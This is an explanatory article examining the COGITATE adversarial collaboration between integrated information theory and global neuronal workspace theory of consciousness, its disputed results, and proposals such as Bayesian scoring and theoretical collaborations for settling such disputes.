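*Nature* asked Hakwan Lau, who defends a rival theory, to review the consortium's paper. In his July 2023 review, he objected that the consortium had not carefully laid out where in the brain it would test each prediction. According to The New York Times, he wrote that it was hard to argue convincingly that the project "really tests the theories in a meaningful way". He posted the review online that August under a title that begins "Where is the 'posterior hot zone'?", referring to the posterior region where IIT's proponents expect to find the maximum of phi.

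The consortium defined its regions in advance, in consultation with the theorists, using a standard atlas that divides the cortex along its folds. But an atlas can only make a boundary precise after someone has decided which areas a theory is about, and the two theories overlap. IIT's hot zone covers parts of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes, and GNWT's workspace also includes parietal areas. In the fMRI data, the classifier distinguished faces from objects in a parietal area as well, and supporters of either theory could claim that result.

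A larger region also makes it easier for a theory to pass, because it offers more chances of finding a few electrodes that behave as predicted. IIT met its criterion for lasting activity with 25 of 657 posterior electrodes. GNWT's prediction failed even though any of 655 prefrontal electrodes could have supported it, so a generous boundary makes that failure stronger evidence against the theory. Doubts about the boundaries therefore weaken IIT's positive result more than GNWT's negative one.

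Some results depend less on where the boundaries between brain regions are drawn. In fMRI, the teams ran the classifier on one small patch of brain after another without fixing the regions first, and the results closely matched the intracranial ones. They also tested whether adding prefrontal signals improved decoding, using several definitions of the prefrontal cortex, and found no improvement with any of them.

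### The synchronization test

The measurement problems were most serious for the third prediction. IIT could pass only if synchronization with V1/V2, the first two visual areas of the cortex, lasted from 0.3 seconds after the image appeared until it disappeared.

The teams used a measure called pairwise phase consistency. On each trial, two rhythms of the same frequency differ in phase by some angle θ. The measure is the average of cos(θⱼ − θₖ) over all pairs of trials j and k. If one rhythm always runs 40 degrees ahead of the other, every pair contributes 1, so the average is 1. If the difference varies at random from trial to trial, the average is close to 0.

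#### Too few electrodes

IIT's proponents objected that 12 electrodes in V1/V2, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex, barely sampled the areas their prediction concerned. The statistics partly support this objection. The intracranial data were between 1.15 and 4.9 times as probable if the predicted posterior synchronization was absent as if it was present. A ratio of 1.15 is almost no evidence of its absence, and 4.9 is moderate evidence. For the prefrontal synchronization that GNWT predicted, the range was 2.6 to 5.3, so the evidence against it was somewhat stronger, but not overwhelming.

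According to Chis-Ciure, Dehaene also attributed GNWT's bad results to limited electrode coverage and coarse signals. Coverage is a weaker excuse for GNWT, because there were many prefrontal electrodes. Coarse signals might explain why the classifier failed on orientation, since the consortium had no recordings from single neurons. They explain the missing offset burst less well, because the recordings did show responses at onset.

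#### The relaxed rule

Under the preregistered plan, the synchronization analysis included an electrode only if its activity stayed raised in three successive time windows, the last ending 1.5 seconds after the image appeared. The consortium relaxed this rule because electrode coverage was sparse, and listed the change as a deviation. According to IIT's proponents, an increase in any one window was now enough. They argued that the looser rule brought in areas unlikely to contribute to the experience, and that electrodes with brief responses could make the synchronization look brief too.

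Ferrante and colleagues answer that the stricter selection gave similar results, which is a reasonable reply to the charge that the new rule caused the failure. But the stricter selection leaves even fewer electrodes, which worsens the shortage.

#### Was gamma part of the prediction?

Gamma rhythms run at roughly 30 cycles per second and above, and researchers associate them with the firing of neurons. The published paper and IIT's proponents both describe IIT's prediction as sustained gamma synchronization. Chis-Ciure found that the preregistered criteria for passing and failing did not mention gamma. After the results, IIT's proponents suggested that the relevant rhythms might be slower, and pointed to the synchronization that the teams had found between 2 and 25 cycles per second.

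IIT would not have passed even if slower rhythms had been acceptable from the start, because the slow synchronization ended within 0.75 seconds, while the images used in the analysis stayed on for 1.0 and 1.5 seconds. The dispute about gamma matters more for the next experiment, in which a prediction about slower rhythms would be new.

#### A second measure

The consortium added a measure based on amplitude, the strength of a signal, only after the phase-based analysis had found no support for either theory. There was a technical reason for this, since noise easily disturbs estimates of phase from recordings that pool many neurons. But trying another measure after a null result gives researchers a second chance to find an effect, and the consortium labelled these analyses as exploratory.

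The second chance mainly helped GNWT, since the prefrontal link now appeared in the predicted time window. Coverage was again unequal, with only four patients contributing to the analysis of links with V1/V2, compared with 19 for the prefrontal links with face-selective areas and 14 for those with object-selective areas. For faces, the V1/V2 data were only 1.3 times as probable without a link as with one, so they provide almost no evidence either way. Chis-Ciure adds that in the task-relevant trials the results differed between recording methods and did not settle either theory's prediction.

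#### Did several methods make up for the gaps?

Ferrante and colleagues answer more broadly that they combined three methods so that each would compensate for the others' weaknesses, and that the theory leaders agreed to this before data collection. This answer is persuasive for the missing offset burst, because the intracranial recordings alone were precise in time and sampled the prefrontal cortex well.

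It is less persuasive for posterior synchronization. fMRI covered V1/V2 evenly and did find a link with the face-selective area, but it is too slow to show whether the link was sustained or brief. MEG is fast enough, and its results supported the absence of gamma synchronization, with ratios above 3. However, the teams had chosen the MEG regions using a broad mixture of frequencies. IIT's proponents objected that this combined active areas with suppressed ones, whereas their prediction concerned only active areas. No single method was fast, precise and well placed in V1/V2.

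IIT's proponents hope that denser recordings in animals will resolve the question. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Tononi and Koch, describes a plan for tests in monkeys and mice.

### Objections before and after the results

Melloni and colleagues had their protocol accepted for publication in May 2022, more than a year before the consortium presented its results. Critics and proponents raised most of the specific objections only afterwards.

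| Objection | When it arose | Effect if correct |
|---|---|---|
| No unseen images for comparison | Before; the plan included a second experiment to supply them | Weakens both theories' successes |
| Prefrontal signals may reflect later thoughts | Before in general form (Block, by 2020); applied to COGITATE in 2024 | Weakens GNWT's success with category |
| Experience may end before the image does | After | Excuses GNWT's missing offset burst and weakens IIT's success with lasting activity |
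| Unclear region boundaries | After, in Lau's review | Mainly weakens IIT's success with lasting activity |
| Too few V1/V2 electrodes; relaxed rule | After | Excuses IIT's missing synchronization |
| Slower rhythms than gamma | After | Would excuse IIT only if brief synchronization also counted |
| Phase too noisy to measure well | After, from the consortium | Excuses both theories' failures on synchronization |

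A late objection can still be correct. The data show how many electrodes were in V1/V2, and anyone can check the relaxed rule against the preregistration. But the suggestions that experience ended early or that the rhythms were slower revise what the theorists had accepted or predicted, and COGITATE's data cannot confirm either one.

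## Can such a test settle the dispute, and what have later collaborations changed?

Before brain recordings can count for or against a theory, someone has to decide what result would be a pass, how much weight each result gets, and which part of the theory each result supports or undermines. The COGITATE researchers set pass and fail criteria in advance and gave some predictions more weight than others. They did not specify which part of a theory each result would support or undermine, and much of the argument over their findings has been about that.

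### From results to verdicts

Melloni and colleagues planned to mark a prediction green if it held, red if it failed, and yellow if the result was negative but the limits of the methods might explain it. A yellow result would "challenge" a theory without refuting it. When the consortium presented its results in New York in June 2023, it showed them in a red and green chart. People can easily read such a chart by counting squares, although the predictions were never meant to count equally.

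The weights depended on how central a prediction was to its theory and how well each recording method could test it. For example, fMRI is too slow to follow a burst of activity, so the test of how the brain maintains an image relied on MEG and intracranial recordings. To pass that test, IIT needed both lasting activity and lasting information about the image, while GNWT needed only the two bursts of activity, because the researchers expected image-specific information to be hard to detect when the image disappeared.

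These weights were categories, such as critical and non-critical, rather than numbers. Nobody had decided how much a missing offset burst should count against GNWT compared with how much missing synchronization should count against IIT. Ferrante and colleagues themselves call for a formal framework for combining such results quantitatively.

### Did GNWT pass the decoding test?

The *Nature* paper contains two versions of the rule for decoding. In the results section, a theory passes only if the classifier can decode both category and orientation, each for at least some of the images. In the discussion, Ferrante and colleagues describe a "lenient falsificationist approach" in which evidence for any one feature was enough to rule out failure. The classifier could decode category from the prefrontal cortex but mostly not orientation, so GNWT fails under the first rule but not the second.

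The published protocol supports the stricter version. Melloni and colleagues described the critical test as whether decoding of category and orientation carries over from one task to the other. The consortium's chart of possible outcomes is less clear. It defines a pass as decoding of category and orientation, and a failure as no decoding of category and orientation, which could mean that either one is missing or that both are. If both must be missing, a theory neither passes nor fails when only one feature is decoded. That would explain the lenient wording, but it is hard to reconcile with the statement that a theory fails otherwise. The final chart shows GNWT's decoding prediction as partly supported.

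IIT also benefited from a lenient rule on the prediction about maintenance, which required each theory to show its pattern for only one feature. IIT passed on category even though information about orientation faded. If the researchers had required both features in every test, both theories would have failed all their critical tests. With the lenient rule in every test, GNWT passes one of its three critical tests and IIT passes one of its two.

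### Explaining failures away

Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who popularized adversarial collaboration, advised the project's leaders but did not expect it to convert anyone. According to Kirkeby-Hinrup (2024), in *Quantifying empirical support for theories of consciousness*, Melloni quoted him at the New York event as saying "No one changes their mind". Kahneman had declined to take part in the presentation for that reason.

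The theorists have so far proved him right, since both camps blamed the recordings for their failed predictions. Even so, consortium member Rony Hirschhorn told Middlebrooks that the project was "an overall win" because both theories had "some homework to do" (*Oscar Ferrante, Rony Hirschhorn and Alex Lepauvre discuss putting integrated information*, 2025).

Kirkeby-Hinrup thinks the deeper problem is that scientists normally revise a theory when a prediction fails, and nobody has said how many failures, or what kind, should make them give it up. The threshold may depend on who is defending the theory.

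The protocol already left some room to dispute a result against GNWT. Melloni and colleagues wrote that GNWT predicts a burst when an image disappears if the person consciously detects the disappearance, and that the workspace can turn to other thoughts while an image stays the same. They then assumed that participants would experience each image for as long as it was on the screen. The final criteria required bursts at onset and offset, whether or not the person consciously detected the disappearance. Dehaene in effect restored this condition when he questioned whether the experience had lasted, but he had also accepted the assumption that made it unnecessary.

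The consortium took its framework from Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who held that researchers protect a theory's core by adjusting the assumptions around it when predictions fail. They may do this as long as the revisions yield new testable predictions and at least some of those come true. By this standard, IIT's proponents can switch to slower rhythms if they then test for them. Dehaene could likewise predict that the offset burst will appear on trials where participants report having experienced the image to the end.

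Ferrante and colleagues cite Lakatos in support of giving failed predictions more weight than confirmed ones, but he thought that researchers always work with theories that face known failures, and that successful new predictions matter more. He also thought that scientists recognise an experiment as decisive only in hindsight, after a rival theory has explained the old theory's successes. As Chis-Ciure points out, this leaves open what anyone can justifiably claim from a single test when the results arrive.

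Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, and the philosopher Tim Bayne have argued that adversarial collaboration can be useful even if it doesn't change the theorists' minds, because it can persuade onlookers and improve how researchers test theories. This seems right to the extent that onlookers can compare a theorist's excuse with what they agreed to beforehand. The *Nature* paper suits that purpose because the consortium printed its own interpretation alongside those of the two camps and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. But onlookers also need to know what the opposite result would have meant for the theory.

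### How deep should the credit go?

Chis-Ciure describes a "one-way evidential ratchet" in which supporters credit the whole theory when a prediction succeeds, but blame an electrode, a frequency band or some other auxiliary when it fails. To stop this, he proposes that a success should support only the parts of a theory that a failure would have counted against. For example, if a failure would have counted only against IIT's claim about the posterior cortex, a success supports only that claim, not the mathematics of phi.

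Before seeing the results, researchers would have to preregister what each possible outcome would count against and what the theory's proponents have agreed to change in response. The proponents could still revise the theory afterwards, but the revised version would keep support only for the parts that had not changed, and the old failure would remain on record.

An example with invented numbers shows what is wrong with the ratchet. Suppose a theory's core has a probability of 0.6, and an auxiliary assumption, such as the claim that the predicted mechanism produces a measurable rhythm, has an independent probability of 0.5. The predicted result has a probability of 0.9 if both are true and 0.2 otherwise. Its probability is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 if the core is true, and 0.2 if the core is false. Its overall probability is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.41.

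After a success, the core's probability is 0.33/0.41, or about 0.80. After a failure, it is 0.27/0.59, or about 0.46. The same calculation gives the remaining values in the table, which are for the auxiliary.

| | Before the test | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Auxiliary assumption | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.32 |

A failure lowers the probability of the auxiliary more than that of the core, but it lowers both. If a theorist raises the core's probability to 0.80 after a success but blames a failure entirely on the auxiliary and leaves the core at 0.60, the core's average probability after the test will be 0.41 × 0.80 + 0.59 × 0.60, or about 0.68. Correct updating keeps that average at 0.60. Otherwise, merely planning the experiment would be a reason to become more confident in the core, which makes no sense.

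A theorist can reduce the effect of a failure by arguing that the auxiliary was doubtful all along, but this also reduces the support a success would have given. If the auxiliary's probability is 0.2 instead of 0.5, a failure lowers the core's probability only to 0.55, and a success raises it only to 0.72. The example also gives a kind of answer to Kirkeby-Hinrup's question about how many losses are enough. If every test relies on a new auxiliary with a probability of 0.5, and the other numbers stay the same, six failures in a row lower the core's probability to below 0.05.

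#### What COGITATE left open

Chis-Ciure applied his principle to COGITATE's third prediction, on synchronization. He found no rule in the preregistration for which part of a theory a success would support or a failure would count against, and nothing that matched successes with failures. If the data were good enough, the failure counts only against IIT's claims about connections in the posterior cortex. But if the prediction had succeeded, nothing in the preregistration would have stopped IIT's supporters from claiming support for the whole theory. He doesn't call this an oversight, because no tool existed for recording such rules.

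By the same principle, GNWT's supporters can count the burst of prefrontal activity at onset as evidence for their account of the prefrontal cortex, but they can't also count it as evidence for the workspace itself, as Dehaene did, because nobody had agreed on a result that would have counted against the workspace.

#### Is it rational to blame the auxiliary?

The main objection to the principle is that blaming an auxiliary assumption can be rational. If researchers have good reason to trust a theory's core and little reason to trust their assumptions about an electrode or a frequency band, they should mostly blame those assumptions when a prediction fails. A rule that made them give up the core would penalise theories for relying on uncertain measurements.

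Chis-Ciure agrees that the blame can be unequal. His principle requires only that some possible outcome would have counted against the core, however weakly, and that the researchers recorded this in advance. In the example, a failed prediction lowers the core's probability from 0.60 to 0.46, so a theorist who had recorded those numbers beforehand could credit the core if the prediction succeeded.

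This is a good answer, but it makes the principle fairly easy to satisfy. Proponents could expose the core to a tiny risk and then credit it with a success. Chis-Ciure accepts this and leaves probability models to determine how much credit the core gets. He also accepts that a complete model would make his principle redundant, since it would show how far each result bears on the theory. The principle is therefore most useful while no such model exists, as is now the case in consciousness research.

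### Replacing verdicts with probabilities

Andrew Corcoran, Jakob Hohwy and Karl Friston proposed in 2023 that adversarial collaborations should use Bayesian models, in which each theory assigns probabilities to the possible results. Likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly a result favors one theory over another, then replace verdicts. Chis-Ciure describes a precise prediction as a riskier bet that gives a theory more support if it succeeds. A theorist who blames mitigating factors for a surprising result may be behaving rationally, but must state in the model how plausible those factors were.

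This addresses COGITATE's lack of agreed probabilities and its crude verdicts. The consortium had intended something similar, since Melloni and colleagues wrote that the combined results would determine how likely the data were under each theory. The *Nature* paper instead reports how strongly the data support the presence or absence of each effect. But someone has to supply the probabilities, and a theory stated only in words doesn't provide any. The two camps could disagree about them as much as they already do about electrodes.

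INTREPID, a consortium also funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, has adopted a Bayesian scheme of this kind. It compares IIT with two theories on which the brain perceives by predicting its sensory input and correcting its errors. Active inference ties consciousness to choosing actions that reduce uncertainty, while neurorepresentationalism ties it to combining information across the senses and levels of processing.

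Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues (2026) describe one of its studies in *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*. Each eye has a blind spot, a small area of the visual field that the eye cannot see. The patch of visual cortex that represents this area gets no direct input from that eye, although the other eye covers the same area. Participants wear red and green glasses that let the researchers show an image to one eye at a time. They judge the distance between two dots on either side of the blind spot, the size of a circle around it, and the curve of a moving object's path beside it. The researchers compare these judgements with those made elsewhere in the visual field and through the other eye. They plan to test 32 people in each experiment.

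The theories make different predictions about the same judgements:

- **IIT:** Space should look different around the blind spot, because the connections in that patch of cortex are different. There may seem to be less space there.
- **Active inference:** Judgements should be just as accurate on average, but more variable.
- **Neurorepresentationalism:** There should be little or no distortion, because the brain can rely on the intact areas around the blind spot.

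This avoids one of COGITATE's main weaknesses, that it tested each theory mostly in the part of the brain that the theory links to consciousness. It also measures experience more directly, because participants report how the space looks. IIT is mainly at risk, because only IIT predicts a clear distortion, and earlier experiments had found little or none. Abbatecola and colleagues simulated the results that each theory predicts, so readers can see in advance which results would support it.

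The protocol also has stricter rules for amendments. The Glasgow and Toronto teams and the leading supporters of all three theories must agree to any change, and the researchers must publish the reason for it. This should prevent disputes like the one over COGITATE's relaxed rule for choosing electrodes.

Other weaknesses remain. Neurorepresentationalism allows for a "modest" distortion, which Abbatecola and colleagues define by a modestly significant p-value. This limit is vague because a p-value depends on the number of participants and the noise in the data as well as on the size of the distortion. IIT's prediction also relies on assumptions about how neurons in the visual cortex connect to one another, so if no distortion appears, IIT's supporters could blame those assumptions and keep the core of the theory. The team expected to have results by the end of 2025.

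### Weighing the evidence that already exists

Kirkeby-Hinrup, a philosopher at Lund University who also reviewed the *Nature* paper, objects on other grounds. Collaborations like COGITATE compare a few theories in a few experiments, take years and cost millions of dollars. If theorists revise a theory after it loses, someone has to pay for another collaboration to test it. And if two projects compare the same theories but favour different ones, nobody knows how to combine the results.

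He proposes to use the findings that supporters of each theory already cite. Every theory starts with the same probability, for example 0.04 if there are 25 theories. Reviewers then assess each argument that links a finding to a theory. They reject it if it misdescribes the finding or its conclusion doesn't follow. Otherwise they grade it as coherent but untestable, coherent and testable, or accepted, which means that researchers have tested it and the argument is sound. They also grade the finding by how often other researchers have replicated it. The method then converts the grades into numbers for a calculation modelled on Bayes' theorem.

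This method would help with COGITATE's narrow scope, since it can cover every theory and combine many kinds of evidence. But the choice of grades and numbers can be arbitrary, as Kirkeby-Hinrup discusses at length. The method also depends on what supporters have chosen to study and cite, and few of the experiments that Yaron and colleagues surveyed challenged a theory. Even a finding that many laboratories have replicated shouldn't favour one theory over a rival if it is equally probable under both.

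### Collaborations without experiments

None of these methods tests the mathematics of IIT directly. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, offer a procedure for disputes that experiments can't easily resolve. One person defends a theory and another criticises it, if possible with a neutral mediator:

1. They identify the main points of disagreement and agree on what would change their minds.
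2. The critic formulates the strongest version of the theory and practises defending it, while the defender checks it for mistakes.
3. The critic develops objections, and the defender makes sure that they address the actual theory.
4. The defender answers using only ideas from published work on the theory. They repeat the last two steps as often as necessary.
5. The critic concedes that a new and non-obvious argument has met an objection, or the defender concedes that the theory needs a revision or addition. Both can happen in the same collaboration.

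McQueen and Müller developed the procedure while working on each other's theories. In one project, McQueen defended an IIT-based proposal that consciousness causes quantum states to collapse. Together with a mediator, they found that the theory's equations need surprisingly many extra terms to make the speed of collapse depend on differences in what experiences are like.

A similar project could examine the argument that grid-like connections produce high phi, which links IIT's core to COGITATE's predictions about the posterior cortex. It would be much cheaper than another brain-imaging study and could show whether a failed prediction about that region is evidence against the core. However, the procedure has its own bias, because the participants judge their own progress and publish only if they think they have made some. Outsiders may therefore never hear about the objections that led nowhere.
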